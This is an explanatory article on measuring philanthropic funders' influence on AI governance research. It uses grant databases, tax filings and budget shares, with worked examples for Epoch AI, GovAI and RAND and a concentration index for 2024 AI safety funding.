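# Measuring Funder Influence on AI Governance Research with Grant and Publication Data

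## What is the claim that funders chose AI governance's topics?

AI governance research is the study of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in universities, think tanks and non-profit organizations study subjects ranging from discrimination by hiring software to the rules a government might set for the largest AI models. Some of them depend on philanthropic grants. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the funder mentioned most often in arguments about those grants.

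Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs. In 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* described Open Philanthropy as funded mainly by the couple and as one of the most prominent backers of technology policy work. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it reported growing contributions from other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

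Open Philanthropy had a strong preference about which AI governance topics to fund. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser, its head of AI governance grants, explained that it concentrates on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and above all on the catastrophes such AI might cause. The definition covers any kind of AI with effects that large. Muehlhauser's example was a set of quite narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command and so cause an unintended war. Muehlhauser also wrote that relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus, and found it understandable that others did not, because the issues are speculative, lie beyond most actors' planning horizons and may be intractable until later.

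### The charge

Critics say that a few funders, especially Open Philanthropy, shifted AI governance research towards catastrophic risk from future AI and away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, damage to jobs and wages, and surveillance.

Politico brought a version of this complaint to a wide public in late 2023, when its reporter Brendan Bordelon began a series on the influence of Open Philanthropy and the organizations around it. The *Catalogue of Politico Reports and Other Cited Articles* recounts the series, and Lazzaro (2023) summarized the October report for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on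 AI legislation had such a fellow. Politico described a network pushing Washington towards long-term risks, a focus that "critics fear will divert Congress from more immediate rules" on technology companies.

However, Politico reported on political staff. A fellow can change what a senator works on without changing what academics study, so the report is weak evidence about funders' influence on research.

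A position paper from AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates the social effects of automated systems, comes closer. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (September 2025), Müller and Spielkamp criticized effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money or work does the most good, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. They wrote that both receive outsized resources, and named Open Philanthropy among the influential organizations. They argued that this way of thinking treats speculative disasters as calculable and so turns "attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today toward imagined catastrophes tomorrow".

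Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, and they accept that research on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They object to a calculation in which even a small chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs any present injustice. But that describes the influence of an idea. A researcher might find the calculation convincing and change topics without ever receiving a grant, and philanthropists would then have had little to do with the change.

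Two academic works give funding a larger role. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff traced the history of the organizations and donors concerned with extreme AI risk. They wrote that sustained funding allowed Open Philanthropy "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", including fellowships, conferences, academic research and support for new organizations. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* gives a similar role to the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried used the fund to finance effective altruist and longtermist causes in 2022, until his exchange went bankrupt and the fund ended. According to the paper, the fund's grants strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities and widened their influence on how outsiders think about AI.

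Both works are mainly about AI safety, a field that includes a lot of technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. Governance research is smaller and more mixed, and its lawyers, sociologists and political scientists may have other sources of income. A funder could dominate technical safety research but have little presence in governance, or the reverse, yet critics often cite funding for one as proof of influence over the other.

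The argument has also moved into party politics. In September, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Blaming a movement for public alarm is different from blaming funders for the neglect of discrimination or surveillance, even if the target is much the same.

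### The reply

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, answers that it entered an area few others would fund. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that when it began this work in 2015, few philanthropists were engaged in it and there were not many obvious things to fund. The funder also compares causes partly by how little philanthropic money each already attracts. On this view, its grants filled a gap without taking anything from anyone else.

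Berger and Oehlsen add that they gave grantees wide freedom and funded people who disagreed with the organization and with one another. Their example is two papers, both from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, that pointed in opposite directions on whether AI language models make biological attacks easier. This is decent evidence that the funder did not buy conclusions, but it does little to rebut the claim that the funder chose topics, because both groups were studying a catastrophic risk. The funder is also not neutral between catastrophic risks and smaller-scale harms, since Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive".

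The appeal to neglect also implies that Open Philanthropy changed the field, because if few others would have paid for the work, there would have been less of it without Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving itself claims to have "jumpstarted" AI safety and security, including governance, though it said so while inviting new donors to join it and so had a reason to present its influence as large. The funder and its critics therefore roughly agree that the money increased work on catastrophic risk, but they disagree about whether it drew anything away from work on present harms.

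Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, 10 on catastrophic risk and 90 on present harms. If new grants pay newcomers to write 50 more papers on catastrophic risk, that topic's share of all papers rises from 10% to 40% (60 of 150). If the grants instead persuade existing researchers to switch 30 papers from present harms to catastrophic risk, the topic share also rises to 40% (40 of 100). But the number of papers on present harms stays at 90 in the first case and falls to 60 in the second. The funder's reply describes the first case and the critics' charge describes the second, so testing the charge requires counts as well as shares.

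### Four claims inside the charge

The charge bundles together several statements, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for the rest. Taken apart, they are:

1. Funding is concentrated. One funder, or a handful, supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI governance research.
2. Funded topics differ from unfunded ones. Researchers with this money study catastrophic risk more often than researchers without it.
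3. The field's mix of topics changed. Catastrophic risk takes up more of the literature than it used to, and present harms take up less.
4. The money caused the change. Without it, the mix would have developed differently.

The concentration of funding can be measured using grant records and the budgets of the organizations that receive grants. Grant records are public entries in which a funder lists each grant's recipient, amount, date and usually a short purpose. The difficulty is deciding what to count as total funding. Open Philanthropy has a large share in most accounts of AI safety philanthropy, but its share shrinks once the total includes university salaries, government programmes and company research.

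To compare funded topics with unfunded ones, an analyst has to connect grants to papers through the papers' acknowledgements or their authors' employers. The topics are likely to differ, because a funder that looks for neglected subjects will end up with an unusual portfolio even if it influences no researchers. The size of the difference is harder to predict, because Open Philanthropy also funds work on subjects other than distant catastrophe. Muehlhauser wrote that much of the work it funds would concern more immediate issues, provided the work had a decent chance of improving how transformative AI turns out, and that grantees need not be interested in transformative AI. A study of the semiconductor supply chain can qualify, for example, so the funder's motive for a grant is a poor guide to the resulting paper's topic.

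Publications sorted by date and topic can help show whether the mix of topics changed. They must include papers from before the large grants began, so that there is an earlier mix to compare with. Some papers are hard to sort because they fit more than one topic. Campos and Schiff point out that people concerned with AI ethics and people concerned with extreme risk may both care about privacy, manipulation, job losses and independent audits of AI systems. A paper proposing such audits could count as work on present harms or on catastrophic risk, and an analyst who sorts all of these papers one way can create or remove a trend.

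The fourth claim is causal, and grant records and publications cannot establish cause without some further comparison. It also doesn't follow from the other three claims or require all of them to be true. Even if funding is concentrated, funded researchers have unusual interests, and the literature has shifted, the money may not have caused the shift. The money could also have had a large effect without any visible shift, if interest in catastrophic risk would otherwise have fallen and the grants held it steady. The effect does not require one dominant funder either, since twenty small foundations with the same priorities could produce it.

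### Steering, selection and common cause

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth claim, as the hypothetical case of a researcher named Mara shows. In 2021 she publishes on discrimination by hiring software, in 2023 she receives a grant from Open Philanthropy, and in 2024 she publishes on how governments could license the most powerful AI models. An analyst who links grant records to publications sees one topic, then a grant, then a new topic. At least three explanations fit that sequence.

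In one of them, Mara would have stayed with hiring software, but her contract was running out and the only money on offer was for work on advanced AI, so she changed subject to get it. This is *steering*, where a researcher works on a different topic because money is available for it. Without the grant, the 2024 paper would not exist, and there might be another study of hiring software in its place.

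In another, Mara had lost interest in hiring software by early 2022 and was already drafting her licensing proposal when she applied. The funder liked the draft and paid for a research assistant. This is *selection*: a funder supports people already working on a topic, without changing what any of them wants to study. Without the grant, Mara would have written much the same paper, but later or less thoroughly. Selection can still do harm, because a funder that decides who can afford to stay in a field may narrow the field without changing anyone's mind.

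In the last history, Mara is content with her old subject until OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November 2022 and she starts to think that powerful general models are the more urgent problem. The same event persuades the funder to spend more on governance, and the two find each other. This is a *common cause*, an outside event that moves both funders and researchers towards the same topic. Something like this probably did happen. Campos and Schiff describe how, after ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its governance grants while many talented people entered the field. In the same months, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google over AI risks, and the heads of the leading AI companies were among those who signed a statement on extinction risk. Any of these events could have changed a researcher's mind without a grant.

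Both histories can also be partly true. ChatGPT might have made Mara curious about licensing, and the grant might have turned a passing curiosity into three years of work.

To tell steering from selection, an analyst would want evidence that the joined records leave out, such as the date of Mara's first draft, her unsuccessful applications, and what similar researchers did without a grant. Dates alone can mislead, because if Mara knew in 2021 that money for work on advanced AI was coming, she might have started her draft early to be a strong candidate. Steering would then look like selection.

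The same problem arises even with a single grant. Campos and Schiff recount a dispute about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Critics argued that the grant had contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so sped up AI progress. Defenders answered that OpenAI would have raised the money a little earlier, or from somebody else. Both sides knew the donor, the recipient and the amount, but they disagreed about what OpenAI would have done without the money, which grant records don't show.

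## What do grant records and organizational budgets contain, and what do they miss?

Outsiders get most of their information about AI governance research funding from the grant records that funders publish. An analyst can use these records to estimate how much a funder gave an organization, but often not to find out what research the money supported. The organization's budget gives its total income, which the analyst can compare with the grants to see how heavily it relies on that funder.

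### The main lists

Coefficient Giving's records matter most, because it is the biggest funder in AI safety "by far", according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it kept a single database that listed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. Most grants also had a page with a short summary of the recipient's work. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that these summaries ended in mid-2025 and that each of its funds now has a separate list. Many of the largest grants came later, so they have less description than the small grants of earlier years.

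A grant's focus area works more like the name of the budget that paid for it than a description of its topic. Open Philanthropy filed a leadership training programme at the non-profit Speculative Technologies under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It filed general support (money for an organization as a whole, not tied to a project or topic) for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre for AI safety research, under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. An analyst who searches for the advanced AI label will find the leadership programme but miss the AI safety centre. The label also covers both technical and governance research. Some entries are incomplete. For example, a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and complexity theory has no amount, so a spreadsheet total will treat it as zero.

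The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more detailed table that lists each grant's funding round, source of money, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose. Separate columns for the organization and the charity are useful because many projects are not legal entities and receive money through a university or another charity.

However, the fund lists recommendations, which can differ from payments. In 2025 it recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization based in London. According to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, a copy of the entry on a site that collects grant data, only $60,000 was an ordinary grant. The other $696,000 was a matching pledge, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* defines as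 a commitment to match outside donations at some rate, up to a limit. If nobody else had donated, GovAI would have received less than a tenth of the listed amount. The fund can also withdraw recommendations. In October 2026 it publicly withdrew one it had announced days earlier, and the recipient no longer appears among that year's recommendations, although an earlier, faster grant had already gone out.

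EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within effective altruism, runs a database that lists each grant's fund, grantee, payout and project summary. The database replaced long reports in which fund managers explained why they made each grant. The summaries still help somewhat in identifying topics, because the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of EA Funds most relevant to AI, made many small grants to individuals for particular projects before it closed in August 2026. By Manifund's count, the public database lists 700 of the fund's grants, worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' own payout chart shows 823, worth $35.5 million.

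The FTX Future Fund's grant list survives only on an archived website. The listed amounts don't reliably show what grantees kept, since some had to return money after FTX's bankruptcy.

Several projects combine such lists. An early one was the Donations List Website by the researcher Vipul Naik, who describes its data as preliminary and not completely vetted. The largest is now Trace, a downloadable public database from Manifund, a platform that funds projects in public. Trace draws on Naik's site, the funders' lists above, tax filings, recipients' own disclosures and more than a dozen other sources. At its launch in August 2026, it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, with over 4,500 grants and over 700 funders. By November 1, it covered $3.5 billion, over 4,900 grants and over 800 funders. The $700 million increase in under three months probably includes both new giving and older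 giving that Manifund had only just added, so an analysis of Trace should state the download date.

Manifund assigns Trace's cause areas mostly with AI and warns that the labels may be wrong. It also fills gaps with what it calls "best guesses" for funders that do not report their donations. In an extreme case, Trace attributes $47 million to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool of several donors' money, but itemizes only 9% of that. Researchers can use the remaining $43 million or so to help estimate the size of the field, but they cannot sort it by topic without a list of individual grants.

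A larger limitation is that Trace mainly covers AI safety. It includes some grants in other areas, such as animal welfare, because they were in the lists Manifund imported, but Manifund has not tried to cover those areas completely. A foundation that pays for research on discriminatory hiring software could easily be missing. Coefficient Giving's share of Trace is therefore its share of AI safety funding. The critics' charge is about the balance between catastrophic risk and present harms, and Trace mostly covers catastrophic risk.

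### A $6 million gift to RAND

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* is a four-sentence record of a gift to the RAND Corporation, a large American policy research organization. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he allocated the money to the centre named in the title. Trevor Levin, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, recommended the gift. It followed earlier support in July 2024 and fell under the category of potential risks from advanced AI.

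That is more than many records contain, because it identifies the people who made two of the decisions, but it includes no research question, project, researcher or time period. The only hint of a topic is the centre's name, which could cover anything from computer chips to biological weapons. To connect the $6 million to particular papers, an analyst would need the centre's internal accounts or would have to assume that the gift paid for the same share of everything the centre did.

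Open Philanthropy chose RAND and trusted Matheny, Matheny chose the centre, and people at the centre presumably chose the studies. This is evidence that Open Philanthropy did not use this gift to commission particular research. It is weaker evidence against influence in general, because a funder can leave the choice to someone whose priorities it already knows and likes. The gift was also one in a series, so Matheny had reason to think about renewal.

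An earlier gift in the series shows how many different uses one label can cover. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million on the same terms, and Matheny divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. The whole sum is labelled "potential risks from advanced AI", so counting everything under that label as funding for AI risk research would include the money for the graduate school.

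RAND is unusual in having a gift tied to its president's discretion, but vague grant purposes are common. Open Philanthropy's database has ten entries for GovAI between 2020 and February 2025, totaling $13.0 million. About three-quarters of the money is in six grants for general support. Most of the rest went to "field-building", which means bringing people into a field and training them. Only one grant has a research subject in its title. It provided $50,532, or 0.4% of the total, for a workshop on compute strategy (compute is the processing power that AI needs).

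### Missing, moved and repeated grants

Public grant lists can omit large grants, so even a simple sum of dollars can be misleading. In July 2026 Resolution, a new organization for research on making advanced AI act as its developers intend, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) confirms the amount and describes the grant as the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. Manifund noted that the grant was still missing from the public list on November 1. Two other grants that Coefficient Giving had described in public were also missing: over $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute. The list for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund showed 75 grants for 2026, worth $240.6 million, and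 the three missing grants add up to about the same amount.

All three are for technical work or for attracting mathematicians to it. Leaving them out would greatly overstate governance's share of Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2026.

Delay is the most likely explanation for these gaps. Coefficient Giving typically publishes an entry within a few months and sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement, so an analyst can avoid most of the problem by ending the dataset about a year before the present. This doesn't help with grants that the funder withholds on purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an earlier statement of the policy, gives safety and privacy as reasons for withholding a grant, along with the chance that information about politically contentious work would help opponents of that work. A grant for AI legislation is more likely to raise that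 concern than a grant for mathematics. Coefficient Giving says it publishes the vast majority of its grants, so probably few are permanently missing, but a disproportionate share of those may be for governance. Starting in 2023, Open Philanthropy also removed most individuals' names from its records, which makes it harder to match grants to papers by author.

The recorded total for a past year can also change. In the two weeks to October 1, 2026, the 2025 total for another Coefficient Giving fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general, fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund inferred that Coefficient Giving changes the dates or categories of grants as well as adding new ones. Copies of grant records can also use different categories from the original. Open Philanthropy filed GovAI's general support grant of February 2025 under advanced AI, but Longterm Wiki's *GovAI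 — General Support (February 2025)* labels it "Global Catastrophic Risks", a broader heading that Open Philanthropy also used for biosecurity and forecasting. Two analysts using these different sources could therefore report different totals for AI, even if each counted the grant correctly.

Conflicting dates in grant records can make it hard to tell whether a grant came before a change of topic. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, lists a donation of $4,132,488 from Coefficient Giving in April 2024. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* gives the same amount with an award date of February 2025. The two entries almost certainly describe one grant. If Epoch AI began a paper in autumn 2024, whether the grant came first would depend on which date was used.

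Many grants also cover several years, but the lists attach the full amount to one date. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists an $11,510,081 grant, dated April 2025 with a two-year term, to a think tank that works on AI policy and compute governance. If the money is spread evenly over 24 months from April 2025, about $4.3 million falls in 2025, $5.8 million in 2026 and $1.4 million in 2027. A chart of grants by award date instead shows $11.5 million in 2025 and nothing afterwards. Comparing that chart with the think tank's publications could give the false impression that its work on compute in 2026 came after the money had run out.

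A promised grant can also be larger than the eventual payment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million is certain, and that the other $52 million depends on the organization's hiring and its need for compute.

Regranting, in which one funder's money passes through another on its way to a recipient, creates the opposite problem. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund made about $6.7 million in grants that year. Adding the two figures gives about $9.8 million, but only about $6.7 million reached the people doing the work. An analyst can avoid this by counting all money only at its original source or only at its final recipient. Counting by source is better for studying who supplies the money, and counting by recipient is better for studying what it supports.

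Government grant programmes can also include philanthropic money. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme of AI safety research for 2023 and 2024, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Listing $20 million under government and $5 million under philanthropy would count the $5 million twice. Listing all $20 million under government would give the right total but attribute a quarter of it to the wrong funder. The second mistake is worse for a study of influence, because a researcher funded by the programme might thank only the National Science Foundation in a paper, and the paper would then look independent of Open Philanthropy.

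These chains can be long. Open Philanthropy's money helped finance the Long-Term Future Fund. When that fund closed, it put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme that pools donors' money and grants it to applicants. A researcher with a Lightcone Commons grant could be spending money already counted in two other grant lists. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its programme of career grants to the training organization BlueDot Impact, with a grant to support it. Support for individuals may now seem to shrink in one funder's list and grow in another's, even if nothing changes for applicants.

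### What tax filings hide

Budgets can be used to check grant records, because a recipient has to account for its income whether or not the funder has published the grant. For American non-profits, the standard source is Form 990, a public annual return that most tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service. It lists an organization's revenue, spending, assets and leaders' pay.

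The public copy of a charity's tax filing usually does not name its donors. The charity reports its large contributors to the tax authorities but can remove their names from the public copy. A reader might learn that a think tank received $9 million in contributions but not know whether one donor or fifty supplied it.

The funder's tax return is more useful for this purpose because it lists the organizations the foundation pays. *The Rand Corporation*, a page by Grantable, which sells software for finding grants, uses such returns to count nine grants from Good Ventures to RAND over 2023 and 2024, totaling $39.3 million. Returns can reveal grants that are missing from a funder's website, but they become public long after the grants are made. Anyone who combines tax data with Coefficient Giving's list also has to match the entries carefully, because Good Ventures pays many grants that Coefficient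 Giving recommends, and the same grant can appear once under each name.

Some donors give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Tax filings then list that charity as the giver. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, a voluntary list of its larger donations, includes $600,000 that Tallinn gave this way in January 2025. The filings alone would not connect the gift to Tallinn.

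Research groups inside larger bodies may have no separate return. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford about $5.4 million over four years to create a programme in technical AI governance. The university's accounts cover the whole university, so they don't show the programme's total income or the grant's share of it. The same problem arises with a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles money and administration for a project without its own charitable status. Epoch AI, then called Epoch, operated under the charity Rethink Priorities in 2022 and became an independent non-profit only in early 2025, so it has no Form 990 of its own for its first three years. GovAI also has a short record because 2025 was its first full year as an independent organization.

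These gaps fall in the years when AI governance research was developing, and they probably affect university researchers more than think tanks. Budget data is best for recent years and free-standing organizations, the cases in which a large philanthropic share of funding is least surprising.

### How much of Epoch AI's income came from one funder?

Epoch AI is a good case for calculating dependence on funders because it publishes both a dated list of donations and an annual total. It's an imperfect example of governance research, since much of its work measures AI capabilities and computing power, but policymakers and governance researchers use that work heavily.

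Epoch AI (2026) reported raising $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025 and spending $5 million. Its donation list shows $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 and $8.5 million in April, a total of $8.57 million, equal to 83% of the amount raised.

That answer treats April's grant as money for 2025 alone, and ignores what remained from earlier grants. A better method spreads each grant over its term. A grant of A dollars that lasts n months, m of them in the year of interest, contributes A × m/n to that year. Add up these contributions to get the funder's money for the year, F, and let O be income from everyone else. The funder's share is then:

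F / (F + O)

When a multi-year grant is spread across its years, the annual amount has to be used in both the numerator and the denominator. Otherwise an analyst would be comparing one year's portion of the grant with a total that still includes the whole grant.

For Epoch AI, O is $10.3 million minus $8.57 million, or $1.73 million. The two-year grant of $4,132,488 from April 2024 covers all of 2025 and contributes $2.07 million. The $70,000 grant was for improvements to a mathematics test for AI models, and it is reasonable to count all of it in 2025. Epoch AI does not state the term of the $8.5 million grant, so the table shows results for three possible terms, each starting at the beginning of April.

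| Assumed term of the $8.5 million grant | Funder's money for 2025 (F) | Total for 2025 (F + O) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $8.51 million | $10.24 million | 83% |
| Two years | $5.32 million | $7.05 million | 75% |
| Three years | $4.26 million | $5.99 million | 71% |

So Open Philanthropy (its name for most of 2025) supplied between 70% and 85% of Epoch AI's income that year. The share was higher if any of its $6.9 million grant from April 2023 was still funding work in 2025.

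Spreading grants over time also makes the estimate less sensitive to the recorded award date. If an analyst used Good Ventures' date of February 2025 for the $4.13 million grant and booked every grant by award date, Epoch AI would appear to have received $12.7 million from one funder in a year when it raised $10.3 million in total, a share of 123%. With spreading, the same change of date moves the two-year estimate by less than one percentage point, if other income stays at $1.73 million.

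That $1.73 million may be too low. The donations from others that Epoch AI dates to 2025 and gives amounts for already total $1.385 million. That leaves about $345,000 for small donors, a grant of undisclosed size from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and 13 commissioned projects and consultations. This seems little for all of those, and Epoch AI may have counted some of the money in another year. If its other income was $3 million, the two-year estimate would fall from 75% to 64%.

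A simpler approach, which doesn't depend on grant terms, is to compare an organization's spending with its income from other sources. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025 and received about $1.73 million that year from sources other than Open Philanthropy, enough to cover roughly a third of its costs. It also had savings to draw on, since it raised about twice what it spent.

The choice of dates will matter even more in 2026. Coefficient Giving has announced a renewal of $68 million over three years, but Epoch AI lists $22.7 million for October. That is almost exactly a third of the total, so Epoch AI is probably listing the first year's instalment. Recording the whole $68 million in 2026 would make the funder's share look closer to 100% than it is.

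The estimate for GovAI is much rougher. GovAI (2026) reported $11.9 million of expenses in 2025 and thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the philanthropic adviser Longview Philanthropy and smaller donors, but did not say how much each gave. Open Philanthropy's records list two February grants totaling $3.4 million, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists another $2.8 million. Together these grants equal 52% of the year's expenses. Including a May grant mentioned in the June record would raise the share, and counting any of the money toward 2026 would lower it, so the evidence supports no estimate more precise than about half.

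It also matters whether "funder" means the grantmaker or the person who supplies the money. In 2026 Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, became the second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, supplying $29.0 million of the $63.1 million it recommended. Epoch AI received $451,000 from that fund in October. An analyst who treats the fund as fully independent of Moskovitz will understate how much recipients depend on him.

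### What a high share means

An organization that gets three-quarters of its income from one funder is exposed to that funder's preferences. If the funder loses interest, the organization has to find new money, shrink or change what it offers. Its managers know this, so they may avoid proposals they expect the funder to dislike, even if nobody tells them to. Finding this kind of exposure supports the critics' first claim, about concentration, for that organization.

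The 75% figure does not show that the funding changed any research topic. Epoch began in April 2022 and had its first Open Philanthropy grant by June, so it had little earlier agenda for the funder to change. Its founders might have studied the same trends with another funder's money. Open Philanthropy may still have influenced the field by helping Epoch exist while other organizations did not, but the figure would be 75% whether or not it had. A low share does not rule out influence either. A professor whose university pays for everything except a research assistant might change subject for a grant worth 5% of the department's budget.

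Recipients can also influence their funders. Epoch AI depends on Coefficient Giving for money, and it also helps shape Coefficient Giving's priorities. In a comment published in Epoch AI's annual review, Muehlhauser said that Epoch AI's reports often supplied estimates for Coefficient Giving's analysis of when transformative AI might arrive, and that this question is central to Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking.

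Grants for a named project are better evidence of whether funders choose research topics, but they aren't conclusive. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. Epoch AI had already spent part of 2025 building a public database of the largest AI data centres from satellite images and permits, so its interest in the subject came before the grant, which the donation list alone doesn't show. But most of its 2025 income came from Open Philanthropy, and neither its accounts nor the grant records show whether it would have started on data centres without that money.

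## What have published breakdowns of AI grants found?

Epoch AI's accounts show how far one organization relied on one funder. To measure this for a whole field, an analyst has to decide which funders and grants to count. Open Philanthropy's share of the field's 2024 funding can be 30% or 78%, depending on those decisions.

### Open Philanthropy's share in 2024

An independent analyst first tallied AI safety funding in 2023 and updated the figures in January 2025 to cover all of 2024. The analyst added up the AI safety grants listed in the databases of Open Philanthropy and other funds. Where a funder had no usable list for the year, the analyst estimated its giving from the programmes it had announced. The 2024 total was $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, or 57%.

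| Funder | AI safety funding, 2024 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | 57.2% | 0.327 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | 11.9% | 0.014 |
| US National Science Foundation | $10.0 million | 9.0% | 0.008 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | 8.9% | 0.008 |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0 million | 4.5% | 0.002 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0 million | 3.6% | 0.001 |
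| AI Safety Fund (run by an industry group) | $3.0 million | 2.7% | 0.001 |
| Manifund | $1.5 million | 1.3% | 0.000 |
| Others | $1.0 million | 0.9% | 0.000 |
| Total | $111.2 million | 100% | 0.36 |

The last column gives a fuller measure of concentration than the 57% alone, because it also reflects how the other funders split the remaining 43%. Economists call its total the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the sum of every funder's squared share:

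H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H equals 1 if one funder supplies all the money, and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. For this table, H is about 0.36, so the money in its nine rows is as concentrated as if about 2.8 equal-sized funders (1/H) had supplied it. Open Philanthropy's row accounts for nine-tenths of H.

The entry for the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be much too low. The analyst started from $19.86 million of grants for all causes in 2024, but the fund's own chart, as Manifund reports it, shows $41 million for that year. The analyst's figures for the fund's AI safety giving also fall from about $30 million in 2023 to $13.2 million in 2024, while the chart's totals rise. The chart includes gifts as well as grants, so it probably covers money that the analyst did not see. If two-thirds of the larger sum also went to AI safety, the fund's entry would be about $27 million and Open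 Philanthropy's share would drop to 51%. Regranting has less effect, since crediting Open Philanthropy with the money it supplied in the National Science Foundation and Long-Term Future Fund rows raises its share only to about 60%.

Published figures for earlier years are mainly totals. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing extreme AI risk at $330 million by 2023. The analyst's running total was about $336 million, or 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given. The two figures are close, but both come from Open Philanthropy's own data, so neither independently confirms the other. Campos and Schiff give no separate figure for governance grants.

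### Money outside the table

The analyst counted only work on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and openly left out AI's effects on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. This suited the intended readers, mostly people looking for AI safety funding. But it leaves the table with the same gap as Manifund's Trace database. Its numbers would be the same even if funding for research on discrimination had doubled or halved in 2024.

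If other funders gave $100 million a year for the omitted topics, the total would rise to $211.2 million, and Open Philanthropy's share would fall from 57% to 30%. The number of equivalent funders would rise from 2.8 to only 3.1 if one foundation gave all the money, but to 8.2 if ten foundations gave $10 million each.

A sum of that size is realistic. In 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to a joint initiative called Humanity AI, an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Its examples under security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are very different from the catastrophes that Open Philanthropy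 worries about.

However, not all of Humanity AI's money should be counted as funding for governance research, because much of it will pay for other things. In September 2026, for example, Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects in schools, workplaces and the arts. None of the money belongs in figures for 2024, since the foundations planned their first grants for late 2025. It is also hard to know how much of the money is additional. The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* describes the $500 million as "new investments", but a foundation that already supported work on AI and labour might have spent some of its share on the subject anyway.

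The analyst also left AI companies' own safety teams out of the final table, but estimated their cost separately at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. To get this figure, the analyst multiplied the size of the teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture by an average wage, then doubled the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. Adding $32 million to the table lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 44%. The analyst's best guess for university research without money from the usual AI safety funders was about $1 million a year, but the upper bound was $64 million, as much as Open Philanthropy's contribution. The guess depends mostly on how much ordinary research on reliable or explainable AI counts as safety research.

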